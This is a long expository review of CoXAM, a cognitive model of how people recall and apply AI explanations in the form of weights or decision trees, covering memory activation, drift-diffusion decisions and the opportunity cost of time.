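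In the full ACT-R theory, shared attributes can hinder recall in another way, because chunks also receive activation from whatever the person is thinking about, and a concept that belongs to many facts gives less activation to each. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. People recognised a sentence more slowly when its person or place appeared in three sentences rather than one, and practice reduced the difference without removing it. CoXAM leaves this effect out, so it may understate how confusing it is when a tree tests the same attribute at several nodes.

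The activation equation also applies to memories other than explanations. CoAX uses activation to model how people recall whole past cases, and CoXAM uses it to model how they reuse earlier answers.

### How the model stores weights and trees

Each factor in a Weights explanation is one chunk, which the person retrieves by thinking of its attribute. A tree takes more retrievals because CoXAM splits every node into separate chunks. The person has to recall which attribute the node tests, then its threshold, and then which node comes next on the left or the right. The label at the bottom is one more chunk. A path through two nodes therefore takes seven retrievals, and a path through three takes ten.

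Small failure rates add up quickly over a path. If each retrieval succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9 multiplied by itself once per retrieval:

| Explanation in the CoXAM study | Retrievals | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with three non-zero factors | 3 | 0.73 |
| Weights with six factors | 6 | 0.53 |
| Rules, two levels deep | 7 | 0.48 |
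| Rules, three levels deep | 10 | 0.35 |

Forgetting part of an explanation also does more harm when the explanation is a decision tree than when it is a sum of factors. Someone who can't remember what the second node tests can't reach the third, but someone who forgets one factor can still add up the rest and may still get the right answer. In the made-up wine example, the contributions were 260 for alcohol, −80 for vinegar taint and 77 for sulphates, with a constant of −230. Leaving out vinegar taint gives a total of 107, and the answer is still Type 2, but leaving out sulphates gives −50, and the answer is wrong.

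The independence assumed in the table is a simplification. Some people forget more than others, and if the failures are concentrated in a few forgetful people, complete paths are recalled more often overall than the table implies. Some parts of a tree also get more practice than others. Every case passes through the top node, but in an evenly balanced tree with three levels, only one case in four reaches a given node on the third. Suppose a person has done 40 trials at intervals of 40 seconds, with κ = −1 and s = 0.3 as before. A chunk at the top node, used on every trial, has an activation of 0.58, and the person recalls it more than 99% of the time. A chunk on the third level, used on every fourth trial, has an activation of −0.92, and the person recalls it 56% of the time.

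The students' remarks in the think-aloud study fit this account. One student remembered the cutoff at the top of the tree well enough to keep using it, while others stopped partway because they could not recall the deeper nodes. Factors were not always easy to remember either. One student was confident of remembering all of them, but another remembered only the first, "minus 500".

### Accuracy with and without the explanation

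The larger study measured how hiding the explanation affected accuracy. People in the Rules group did much worse in the forward task when they had to work from memory. On the mushroom data, they predicted the AI's output correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree in view and 63.9% of the time without it. On the wine data, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. The Weights group's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions on either data set. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, whereas people can absorb weights more easily.

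The drop in the Rules group is about the size expected from the chain of retrievals. If people guess when a retrieval fails, and so are right half of the time, the group's accuracy above 50% should shrink in proportion to the share of paths they complete. It shrank from 28.7 points to 13.9 on mushrooms and from 24.8 to 13.9 on wine, so people completed roughly half of the paths. That requires each retrieval to succeed about 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the data set and the depth of the tree. This estimate is rough because people had also seen the AI's output after every trial and could have learned something about it without remembering the tree.

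If forgetting works this way, deeper trees and longer lists of factors should be harder to use from memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but the expected difference is small. With 90% success per retrieval and guessing after a failure, accuracy would be about five percentage points lower with a three-level tree than with a two-level tree. The study averaged fewer than 30 people in each combination of data set, explanation and complexity, and may well have missed an effect of that size.

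The result for weights is harder to interpret. On mushrooms, the Weights group got only 65.6% right even with the factors on the screen, so hiding them could not lower accuracy much. The wine task gives better evidence. There, the Weights group got 72.3% right from memory, significantly more than the Rules group's 63.9%. But the two groups had different help. The screen always showed a bar for how high or low each attribute was, which helps someone who remembers that high alcohol means Type 2 more than someone who needs an exact cutoff. As printed in the paper, the Weights tutorial also pointed out the shortcut of watching for very long or short bars on the most important attributes, while the Rules tutorial told people that they did not need to copy the tree down because they would see it again.

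People in the Weights group may not have been remembering the factors at all. They may instead have used feature attribution, a strategy from the think-aloud study in which people replace the numbers with an impression of which way each attribute counts and how strongly. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues raised κ in CoXAM, accuracy fell least for this strategy. On wine, simulated users who relied on it scored 75.5% with the explanation and 73.5% without, while those who followed the tree dropped from 72.1% to 65.5%. CoXAM stores the impressions as chunks too, so they can also be forgotten. They probably hold up better because the simulated user revises them after every trial, when it sees the AI's output, whether or not the explanation was shown. On mushrooms, the strategy was close to chance in both conditions, so its robustness there means little.

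The model does not easily explain the results for the group that saw both kinds of explanation. CoXAM's simulated users in this group mostly followed the tree, which should have made them vulnerable when it was removed. But the real participants, like the Weights group, showed no significant difference. They may have used the weights when they could not remember the tree.

Memory mattered less in the counterfactual task. Raising κ had only a modest effect on CoXAM's accuracy, even for the strategy of moving an attribute across a threshold in the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that participants had largely learned the explanation during the forward trials.

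### Forgetting or giving up

Anderson and Schooler's theory suggests reading κ as the point at which retrieving a memory stops being worth the effort, rather than as a measure of how good someone's memory is. A person considers memories in order of how likely they are to be useful and stops when the next one is not worth considering. If p is the probability that the person needs a memory, G the gain from retrieving it and C the cost of considering it, the search stops when C is greater than pG. The threshold is therefore at p = C ÷ G, and it should fall when a right answer becomes more valuable. *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory* also describes retrieval in ACT-R as a trade-off between the value of the current goal and the cost of retrieval.

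In ACT-R, retrieving a chunk with activation A takes F·e^(−A) seconds, where F is a scaling factor, so weaker memories take longer to retrieve. Marewski and Mehlhorn (2011), in *Using the ACT-R architecture to specify 39 quantitative process models*, model people who judge from memory which of two cities is larger. When such a person fails to recall a fact, noticing the failure takes F·e^(−κ) seconds, where κ is the retrieval threshold. Someone with a lower threshold therefore searches for longer before giving up. Anderson and colleagues report that across many models a retrieval right at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds.

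As a rough example, doubling the gain G halves the probability at which a search stops being worthwhile. This lowers the activation threshold by about 0.7, from −1 to −1.7. If F stays the same, the person now searches for 0.7 seconds instead of 0.35 before giving up. The chance of recalling the factor they read once, a minute ago, rises from 3% to almost a quarter, even though the memory is no stronger than before.

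CoXAM has no such link between effort and recall. It adds one second for each item its simulated users read and two seconds for each calculation, but no time for retrieving a memory or failing to. Following the wine tree from memory takes them 8.3 seconds on average, slightly less than the 8.7 seconds it takes with the tree in view. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fit κ and the opportunity cost γ to each participant as separate parameters. A participant who remembers the tree fairly well but doesn't bother to search memory for it would probably be assigned a high κ, just like a participant who has forgotten it.

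People who forget quickly would also tend to get a high κ, because CoXAM gives everyone the same decay exponent of 0.5. Memory researchers often estimate how fast each person forgets instead. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* reviews an experiment that measured this rate in fifty healthy people and found that it was related to their brain activity at rest. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* attributes such differences to the degradation of stored memories rather than to failures of retrieval. If that also holds over the minutes of a study session, a single threshold is the wrong parameter for representing differences between participants.

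*Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment* uses a more recent form of the activation model, in which each person has their own speed of forgetting, φ. The activation added by each use of a memory decays at its own rate, equal to φ plus e^A, where A is the memory's activation at the moment of use. It therefore decays faster if the memory was already fresh, which explains why spaced practice improves long-term memory. CoXAM doesn't model this effect, so it may overestimate how much of an explanation people would remember a week after a single session of intensive practice.

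Experiments could separate the possible meanings of κ. Faster forgetting matters more as time passes, whereas a higher threshold has the same effect at any delay. For example, if a person has used a chunk once, raising the decay exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers its activation by 0.23 after ten seconds and by 0.64 after ten minutes. To test for willingness to search, researchers could let people learn an explanation, hide it, and only then offer some of them a bonus for correct answers. The bonus would come too late to affect learning, so if it improved recall, part of what CoXAM models as a memory limit would be a decision about effort.

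## Working from an explanation to a prediction: arithmetic, impressions and noise

A person who has the factors or the tree on the screen or in memory still has to work out an answer. In the forward task, CoXAM's simulated users do this with one of three strategies from the think-aloud study, two for Weights and one for Rules. Each strategy points to an answer and gives a number for how clear the evidence is. A noisy decision process then turns that number into a probability of giving that answer and a time to reach it.

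### Three ways to reach an answer

In approximate calculation, students do the multiplying and adding that a Weights explanation requires, but take shortcuts. They skipped attributes that seemed too small to matter. One student dismissed the products for pH and sulphur dioxide as "just fractions of the values". They also rounded heavily, which works unless the total is near zero. When it was, one student said, "the exact math involved is too complicated for me".

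The strategy that Bin Rawshan and colleagues call feature attribution avoids the multiplication. The person looks at the bar showing how high or low each value is and remembers roughly which way each attribute counts. One student saw a very wide mushroom, remembered that the factor for width was negative, and concluded that "maybe it is Type 1".

In CoXAM, the impression of each attribute is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. To judge a case, the simulated user draws a random value from each curve and uses it in place of the real factor. The mean starts at +1 or −1, matching the sign of the factor on the screen, and the spread starts at 1. The user therefore starts out knowing the direction of each attribute's effect but treating all attributes as equally important. This starting point has some support, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite older research on judgement in which adding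 up cues with equal weights did well.

After each trial, the user compares the AI's output with what it expected and revises its impressions. Let x be the attribute's value, p the probability the user gave to Type 2, and y the AI's output, written as 1 for Type 2 and 0 for Type 1. In the standard form of this update, the new spread σ′ and mean μ′ are

1 ÷ σ′² = 1 ÷ σ² + p(1 − p)x²

μ′ = μ + σ′² x (y − p)

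Suppose a wine's sulphates are at x = 1 on a standardised scale, the user's impression of sulphates still has its starting mean of μ = 1 and spread of σ = 1, and the user gives Type 2 a probability of 0.4. If the AI then says Type 2, the mean rises to 1.48 and the spread falls to 0.90. A student described the same kind of revision after noticing a wine with high sulphates: "it contributed to Type 2 more than I thought". The update also changes the impressions of the other attributes, so a user can credit one attribute with the effect of another.

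The strategy for Rules is to trace the tree from the top to a label. Bin Rawshan and colleagues call this attribute-threshold-attribute traversal. The student with the 13% wine had the tree in view and was "able to follow the path". Someone working from memory has to recall each node along the path.

### Noisy evidence and a boundary

CoXAM models the final decision with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for quick choices between two options, such as whether a string of letters is a word. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) describes the idea without much mathematics. A person takes in evidence a little at a time. Each piece is noisy, so the running total wanders, but on average it drifts towards one of the answers. Each answer has a boundary, and the person gives that answer when the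 total reaches it.

The drift is faster when the evidence is clearer. The distance to the boundaries represents caution. When the boundaries are farther away, the person takes longer to decide but is less likely to hit the wrong one by chance. Myers and colleagues note that people seem to control this distance at least partly, because they can speed up or slow down when an experimenter asks them to.

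In CoXAM, the drift is the strength of the evidence E, and each boundary is at a distance a from the starting point. The simulated user sets a by deciding how much effort to make. With diffusion noise ν, the formulas are

P(answer follows the evidence) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2aE/ν²))

average time = (a ÷ E) × tanh(aE ÷ ν²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The CoXAM paper writes the noise as κ in these formulas, as ζ in the text around them and as ν elsewhere. The formulas are exact for the simplest diffusion model, in which the person starts midway between the boundaries, although the paper calls them approximate. They follow from the general results for error rates and decision times in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016).

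For both Weights strategies, the evidence depends on how far the attributes agree:

E = |sum of the contributions| ÷ sum of the contributions' sizes

Suppose three attributes contribute +5, −3 and +1. The total is 3 and the sizes add up to 9, so E is 0.33. If the contributions are +5, +3 and +1, nothing cancels and E is 1. The table shows results for a = 1 and two levels of noise.

| Contributions | E | Follows the evidence, ν² = 1 | Time, ν² = 1 | Follows the evidence, ν² = 2 | Time, ν² = 2 |
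|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5, −3, +1 | 0.33 | 66% | 0.96 | 58% | 0.50 |
| +5, +3, +1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 73% | 0.46 |

The mixed case is less certain and takes longer. CoXAM then models slips by having the user pick an answer at random on 5% of trials.

As printed, the evidence formula drops the sign of the total, so E is never negative. The paper uses E to calculate the probability of answering Type 2, so the formula, taken literally, would make every simulated user lean towards Type 2 in every case. The sensible reading, which the table uses, is that the formula gives the probability of choosing the answer indicated by the sign of the total.

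The table shows that, for the same boundary, more noise makes choices less accurate but faster, because a total that wanders more widely hits a boundary sooner. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also say that accuracy falls, but they say that choices become slower. Noise slows people down only if they move the boundaries outwards to compensate. With ν² = 2, a user who doubles a gets back to 66% and 88% accuracy, but the two decisions now take 1.93 and 1.52, twice as long as they did with less noise.

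This is an unusual way to use the drift-diffusion model. Researchers typically set the noise to 1 and estimate the drift from people's behaviour, which makes the drift a signal-to-noise ratio, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains. *A race to belief* (2025), for example, estimated the drift from people's choices between an AI and a human as a source of information. The average drift was 1.26 towards the AI in situations about knowledge and 0.70 towards the human in social ones. CoXAM instead calculates the drift from the explanation and the case, before anyone has answered, and estimates the noise for each person. This lets it make predictions about a new explanation, but those predictions depend on whether the evidence formula is right.

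Noise is also hard to tell apart from lack of effort. In the formula for the answer, a and ν appear only as a ÷ ν², so a careful person with a lot of noise and a hasty person with little noise can give the same pattern of answers. Response times would separate the two, which is why diffusion studies normally fit answers and times together. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to people's answers and did not try to match their response times precisely. A participant's high ν may therefore partly reflect a lack of effort.

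### What the model treats as clear evidence

The formula for E always gives 1 for a user who considers only one attribute, because no other attribute can disagree with it. In the mixed case above, a user who considers only the +5 gives the positive answer 88% of the time rather than 66%. Oddly, ignoring the other attributes makes the user more accurate and faster. But if the contributions are +5, −3 and −3, the total is −1 and the negative answer is correct. A user who considers all three gives that answer 55% of the time, while one who stops at the +5 gives it only 12% of the time. This seems a reasonable model of a person who settles on one striking attribute and feels sure.

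The constant in a Weights explanation is more of a problem, because the printed formula covers only the attributes. In the made-up wine example, the contributions were 260, −80 and 77, and the constant was −230. If the constant counts as one more contribution, E is 27 ÷ 647, or 0.04, and at a = ν = 1 the user is right about the total's sign only 52% of the time. Leaving it out raises E to 0.62, and the user follows the evidence 77% of the time, but the sum has the wrong zero point and gives the wrong answer for many other wines.

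For the tree, CoXAM measures the evidence, E, by adding up how far each value on the path is from its threshold. If a wine has 13% alcohol, a vinegar taint of 0.40 and sulphates of 0.77, those values are 2, 0.16 and 0.27 away from the thresholds of 11, 0.56 and 0.5, so E is 2.43. With a = ν = 1, the user follows the tree 99% of the time. Almost all of that certainty comes from alcohol, partly because its numbers are larger, so the result depends on the units unless the model rescales the values first. A large distance at the top of the tree can also mask a small one further down, even though a mistake at either node may lead to the wrong label.

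More importantly, evidence from the tree has no upper limit, whereas evidence from weights cannot exceed 1. At the same level of effort, the choice of formula therefore gives the tree an advantage. The simulated user can make up for it by putting more effort into the weights, but that takes time.

### Arithmetic against impressions

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the model to each participant and then compared the simulated users' accuracy with each strategy. Impressions gave higher accuracy than arithmetic on wine (73.3% against 48.1%) but lower accuracy on mushrooms (52.8% against 62.7%). These figures combine trials with and without the explanation. The next table gives accuracy and standard errors for trials with the explanation in view.

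| Strategy | Wine | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate calculation | 48.6% ± 5.5 | 64.6% ± 1.4 |
| Feature attribution (impressions) | 75.5% ± 1.9 | 49.4% ± 5.3 |
| Tracing the tree | 72.1% ± 1.3 | 74.6% ± 1.1 |

The strategies behind these numbers were inferred, rather than observed, by using the model to find which would best account for the 340 participants' answers. The simulated users also chose their own strategies, so the simulation isn't a controlled comparison. They mostly used impressions on wine and arithmetic on mushrooms, which probably explains the large standard errors for the other two combinations. The few users who did arithmetic on wine may also have differed from the rest in noise or memory.

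Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the size of the numbers. They argue that sums and differences are easier to estimate with the mushroom factors, which are smaller than the values in the wine data. This is plausible for people, but it is hard to see how it could produce the result in the model. Multiplying every contribution by ten leaves E unchanged, and CoXAM assigns two seconds to each calculation however large the numbers are. The mushroom factors were also not always small, since the student who remembered only "minus 500" was talking about a mushroom attribute.

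Cancellation is another possible cause. If the wine contributions are large but mostly offset each other or the constant, E will be close to zero and arithmetic will be little better than guessing, as in the made-up example. Impressions may not have this problem, because they start with equal weights and change in response to the AI's actual outputs. One could check this by calculating E for the wines and mushrooms in the study. Until someone does, the evidence that the best way to use weights varies with the data is stronger than the evidence that large numbers are the reason.

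### Rules against weights

The human results also depended on the dataset. On mushrooms, Rules beat Weights by 13 percentage points when the explanation was in view (p < .0001). On wine, Weights beat Rules only when participants worked from memory. With the explanation in view, no reported difference on wine met the study's strict criterion of p < .005. In the counterfactual task, Weights beat Rules on wine, 43.6% to 26.8%, but the two did not differ significantly on mushrooms.

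Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest two reasons why Rules did so well on mushrooms. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer labels at the bottom, and the mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree better than a sum. The second reason can explain only part of the result. A participant who applied the weights perfectly would still have scored 90% on mushrooms, because each explanation agreed with the AI 90% of the time. The main obstacle must have been the difficulty of applying the weights.

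Earlier studies disagree about which kind of explanation is better. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, compared LIME's weights with short if-then rules called anchors, such as "no capital gain or loss, never married: income of $50,000 or less". An anchor gives conditions under which the AI almost always produces the same output. The 26 participants had studied machine learning, and they could answer "I don't know". The first result below is for income data after they had seen one explanation:

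| | Weights (LIME) | Rules (anchors) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, when they made a prediction | 68.3% | 100% |
| Cases on which they made a prediction | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Time per prediction | 28.5 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

People with rules were faster and made no mistakes, but they left most of the questions unanswered. Multiplying the first two rows suggests that they predicted about 43% of all cases correctly, compared with 61% for people with weights. After a second explanation, the two groups had about the same precision on the income data. On the reoffending data, their precision was the same after one explanation, but after two it was much higher with rules (95.8%) than with weights (72.9%).

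*Evaluating Explainable AI* tested the same two methods, also on income data, but made people answer every question. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 71% (p = .014), while anchors raised it by 5 points, which could be chance (p = .234). Each estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the study is only weak evidence that LIME's weights are better than anchors' rules. Ribeiro and colleagues let people skip questions, which makes anchors look better because an anchor is useful only for cases that meet its conditions. A decision tree gives an answer for every case, so findings about anchors may not apply to it.

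*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the people in this second experiment with a machine-learning agent. After 16 training examples, the agent was right 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. The order was the same for people, although the agent had no trouble with arithmetic. So weights may have helped partly because they contained more information, regardless of the effort needed to use them. But the agent saw the explanation of the case it was predicting, and a LIME explanation can reveal the AI's output. The human experiment avoided this problem because people saw explanations of different cases from the ones they predicted.

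In the largest of these studies, people worked out the output of a decision tree more accurately than that of a weighted sum. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what a decision tree, a weighted sum (logistic regression) and a small neural network would output. Among the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried, 77% were correct for the tree and 64% for the weighted sum. After a small change to the case, the figures were 77% and 62%. The researchers also counted the operations a computer needs to run each model, much as Payne and colleagues counted the steps in a decision strategy. People took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees.

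CoXAM may help reconcile some of these results. Slack and colleagues' participants filled in every product and sum on a form and saw each model only once, so they had to use arithmetic and had no chance to develop impressions. In CoXAM's simulations, tracing the tree beats arithmetic on both data sets. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, by contrast, people studied 16 explained examples, then made predictions without looking back at them. This is closer to the wine trials from memory, where weights did better and the simulated users relied on impressions. The mushroom data fit this pattern less well, because the Weights group did poorly there despite 40 rounds of practice with feedback. Practice seems to help people with weights only when the impressions they form are good enough for the data.

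## Choosing a strategy when time has a price

People in the Hybrid group saw both the tree and the factors, so they could use either to predict the AI's output. Even people who saw only the factors could choose between doing the arithmetic and going by impressions. CoXAM models these choices by putting a price on time. The value V of a strategy s is

V(s) = U(s) − γ × T(s)

U is the probability that the strategy gives a right answer in the forward or counterfactual task, T is the average number of seconds it takes, and γ is the opportunity cost of a second. Since U is a probability, someone with a γ of 0.01 will give up one percentage point of accuracy to save one second.

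### When the less accurate strategy wins

The table applies this equation to the accuracy and time that Bin Rawshan and colleagues report for their simulated users with the explanation in view. "Impressions" is the strategy they call feature attribution.

| Data and strategy | Accuracy | Time | Value at γ = 0.01 | Value at γ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, impressions | 75.5% | 11.2 s | 0.643 | 0.531 |
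| Wine, tracing the tree | 72.1% | 8.7 s | 0.634 | 0.547 |
| Wine, arithmetic | 48.6% | 11.4 s | 0.372 | 0.258 |
| Mushrooms, tracing the tree | 74.6% | 9.2 s | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Mushrooms, arithmetic | 64.6% | 11.0 s | 0.536 | 0.426 |
| Mushrooms, impressions | 49.4% | 11.2 s | 0.382 | 0.270 |

On wine, going by impressions is 3.4 percentage points more accurate than tracing the tree but takes 2.5 seconds longer. The two strategies are equally good when γ, the value of a second in terms of accuracy, is 0.034 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.014. If γ is higher, tracing the tree is better. On mushrooms, tracing the tree is faster and more accurate than the alternatives, so it is the best choice at any positive γ.

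Bin Rawshan and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why CoXAM's simulated users preferred the tree on both data sets in the Hybrid condition. Impressions were slightly more accurate on wine, but tracing the tree took less time. They quote 9.1 seconds for the tree and 11.1 for impressions, which would put the break-even price nearer 0.017.

The standard errors of the accuracy estimates are 1.9 points for impressions and 1.3 for the tree. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the gap between them runs from about −1 to 8 points, so saving time may not reduce accuracy.

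The time gap depends on CoXAM's rough allowances of one second per reading and two per calculation, which it adds to the decision time from the diffusion model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues meant these allowances to capture only coarse differences between strategies, and a different allowance for reading could easily move the break-even price.

γ also decides fewer choices than one might expect. People in the Rules group had only one forward strategy. In the Weights group, the more accurate strategy was also marginally faster on both data sets when the factors were in view. Going by these averages, the price of time determines the choice of strategy only for the Hybrid group on wine.

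When the explanation is hidden, tracing the wine tree from memory is 65.5% accurate and takes 8.3 seconds, while using impressions is 73.5% accurate and takes 11.0 seconds. The break-even γ rises to 0.030, so someone with a γ of 0.02 should trace the tree while it is on the screen and switch to impressions when it disappears. If people in the Hybrid group did this, it would help explain why their accuracy did not fall significantly when the explanation was hidden.

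People can also guess, which takes almost no time and is right half the time. On wine, guessing has a higher value than tracing a visible tree once γ exceeds about 0.025, so tracing the tree is the best choice only for people whose γ is between 0.014 and 0.025. CoXAM does not include guessing among its strategies, although its simulated users can make very little effort.

### Where the price comes from

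Payne and colleagues' early simulations imposed deadlines by stopping every strategy after 50 steps. Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996), in *When time is money*, studied a different kind of time pressure, in which people can take as long as they like but lose something by waiting. The lexicographic rule, which picks the option that is best on the most important attribute, did very well in their simulations of this pressure.

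They then ran two experiments and found that people generally adapted to the cost of delay. But under this pressure, people received a lower expected payoff when their goal emphasised accuracy than when it emphasised saving effort. Presumably they kept thinking after the extra accuracy was no longer worth the delay.

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) also put a price on time, by reducing people's payoffs from risky choices the longer they took to decide. A higher price made people decide faster, and having less time led to more mistakes. They also show that a rational person's slow decisions can contain more mistakes than their fast ones, even though having less time leads to more mistakes overall. Mixed evidence has the same effect in the diffusion model.

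In these experiments, the researchers charged people for their time. Outside the laboratory, the value of a person's time usually depends on what else they could be doing. *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) uses this idea to explain why thinking hard feels unpleasant. The mental processes needed for demanding work can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use. On this account, people weigh the benefits of the current task against what they give up and feel the result as effort, which pushes them to do less of the task.

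The opportunity-cost account competes with the older view that mental effort uses up a physical resource. The effort budget in *PA-User* is closer to the older view, because its simulated user eventually uses up the budget and can't check anything more. Under the opportunity-cost account, a person who stops checking late in a session could continue but now values something else more. *When do we experience effort?* argues against explaining the feeling of effort as a signal of costs. CoXAM does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because γ describes how people trade accuracy for time, regardless of what effort feels like.

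Research on animal behaviour offers a way to calculate γ, the price of time. As *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* explains, an animal that spends τ seconds on one action gives up the rewards it would otherwise have collected in that time. If rewards arrive at an average rate of R̄ per second, the animal loses τR̄. This loss has the same form as γT, with γ equal to the average reward rate, so γ should be higher where rewards are plentiful.

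Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, tested this prediction on people doing cognitive control, perceptual judgement and task-switching tasks. Participants adjusted their effort to the average reward rate they had experienced. According to Spronkers and colleagues (2026), they became faster and made more errors in the control tasks when the reward rate was high. In CoXAM's terms, they acted as if γ had risen and they had moved their decision boundaries inwards.

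The price of time depends heavily on the working arrangement. If a person had a fixed amount of time and an endless supply of wines, tracing the tree would give a reward rate of 0.083 right answers per second (0.721 ÷ 8.7). The price of each second spent on a wine would then be six times the break-even price of 0.014. But participants in the CoXAM study had a fixed number of trials, so working faster only let them leave sooner. Their price of time therefore depended on what they would do next.

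The participants earned about 0.23 pence per second. If their next job paid the same, a γ of 0.014 would mean a right answer was worth about 17 pence to them. Their pay was flat, so this value would have to come from interest or pride. A high γ could therefore mean that a person is busy or that they don't much care about being right, and the model can't distinguish the two.

### Paying for time or for effort

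CoXAM penalizes a second of multiplication as much as a second of reading. In the mushroom task, the simulated users took 11.0 seconds to do the arithmetic and 11.2 seconds to go by impressions, so the model penalizes the two strategies about equally. But some students in the think-aloud study went by impressions to avoid the multiplication. If people dislike hard thinking in itself, γ doesn't capture all of their reason for avoiding the arithmetic.

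Good evidence supports this dislike of mental effort. In Kool and colleagues' (2010) experiments, people tended to choose the less mentally demanding course of action. A wish to avoid errors, save time or reach their goals at a faster rate did not fully explain this. The tendency appeared even when people were unaware that the options differed in difficulty, though incentives did affect it.

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured how much money people would give up to avoid mental work. They used cognitive effort discounting, the method Vasconcelos and colleagues later applied to mazes. People gave up money to avoid a harder version of a memory task even though it took no longer than the easier one, and they gave up more as the memory load increased. The amounts also varied with age and with how much thinking people generally do.

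These results are a bigger problem for a model that counts only time as a cost than for Kurzban and colleagues' account, in which opportunity cost comes from using mental processes. A harder task may occupy more of those processes for the same number of seconds, and so have a higher opportunity cost. To distinguish this account from an intrinsic dislike of effort, researchers would have to vary what else people could do with their minds while keeping the task the same. If people still paid to avoid hard thinking when they had no better use for their minds, the remaining cost would probably be intrinsic.

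A model can also include both costs. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* uses a model in which people maximise their reward per unit of time, minus a separate cost of effort. In the paper's experiments, people worked at their own pace, earning money for correct responses and losing it for errors. Larger rewards made them faster without making them less accurate, while larger penalties made them slower and more accurate. The model explains this with separate adjustments to how strongly people focus their attention and how much evidence they require before responding.

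CoXAM's simulated users can make only the second adjustment, because they cannot reduce their own noise. They can answer the same case faster only by considering fewer attributes, switching strategy or settling for less evidence. Real people who are paid more may concentrate harder. The value equation also has no separate penalty for a wrong answer. Such a penalty would matter for users such as doctors, whose mistakes can do much more harm than a missed reward.

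### Learning which strategy to use

Under the value equation, people must estimate a strategy's accuracy and time before using it. CoXAM's account of how they do this comes from *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017), which proposes that people learn to predict how well each strategy will perform and choose the one with the best expected balance of benefit and time spent. They can therefore choose badly at first and improve with experience, and they do not have to try every strategy on each new problem.

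In CoXAM, a small neural network called the controller does this learning. Bin Rawshan and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. Each trial has four steps:

1. The controller receives the user's retrieval threshold κ, diffusion noise ν and opportunity cost γ. It also receives each strategy's average time, success rate and frequency of use so far, and the average contribution of each attribute to the total.
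2. It chooses a strategy and a level of effort. For the two forward strategies that use weights, it also chooses which attributes to consider. For a counterfactual change based on the tree, it chooses how far down the tree to make the change.
3. CoXAM works out the probability that this choice succeeds and the time it takes.
4. The controller receives the resulting value V as its reward, and the training algorithm makes choices that earned high rewards more likely in future.

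Because κ, ν and γ are inputs, the same controller can learn to act for a patient user with a good memory and for a hurried one with a poor memory.

The level of effort is the distance a to the decision boundaries in the diffusion model. Suppose the contributions are +5, −3 and +1, and ν is 1. If we ignore reading time and random slips, the best a is about 3.6 when the time penalty γ is 0.014, which gives 92% accuracy in 9.1 seconds. At γ = 0.03, the best a falls to about 2.3, which gives 82% accuracy in 4.4 seconds. If all three contributions point the same way, the same increase in γ lowers accuracy at the best a only from 99% to 98%. A higher time penalty therefore reduces accuracy most when the evidence is mixed.

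A person can adjust their effort after glancing at a wine and noticing that it is a close call. The controller's inputs, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe them, are averages over attributes and past trials that exclude the current case, so it has to choose the effort without information about that case's difficulty. Its reward, however, is more informative than the feedback participants got. After a forward trial, the reward reflects how likely the controller's choice was to succeed, whereas participants saw only whether one particular answer was right.

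Bin Rawshan and colleagues first trained their controller on four other data sets, because a controller with no experience would start with poor expectations about a new data set, and one trained only on that data set would fit it too closely. This training stands in for the experience of making judgements that adults bring to the study. The researchers acknowledge that four data sets are a small sample and may give the controller habits that people do not have.

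The listed training settings are for the counterfactual task. Training took 400,000 steps in sessions of 40 cases, or about 10,000 simulated sessions. The settings include a discount factor, "γ", of 0.8, which makes a reward count for less the further away it is. This γ is unrelated to opportunity cost. At 0.8, a reward five trials ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one. If the forward controller used the same setting, it would undervalue a strategy whose benefits take many trials to appear. That could matter for impressions, which become accurate only after some feedback.

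The model also assumes that two people with the same parameters and history will tend to choose the same strategies. *The Cost of Decision-Making* (Yang, 2023) gives some reason to doubt this. People in the study differed in whether they made decisions from memory or through reinforcement, and their resting brain connectivity predicted which they preferred. Some people may therefore prefer a strategy because their brain carries it out more efficiently, rather than because of how much they value their time.

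When Bin Rawshan and colleagues raised γ, the simulated users considered fewer attributes and became less accurate. They tended to drop the less informative attributes first. Each additional attribute takes at least three seconds to use, because it requires a reading and a multiplication. At γ = 0.014, it is worth considering only if it raises accuracy by more than four percentage points, and at γ = 0.03 the threshold rises to nine. CoXAM's evidence formula may exaggerate the effect, because it rewards users for ignoring attributes that disagree with the others.

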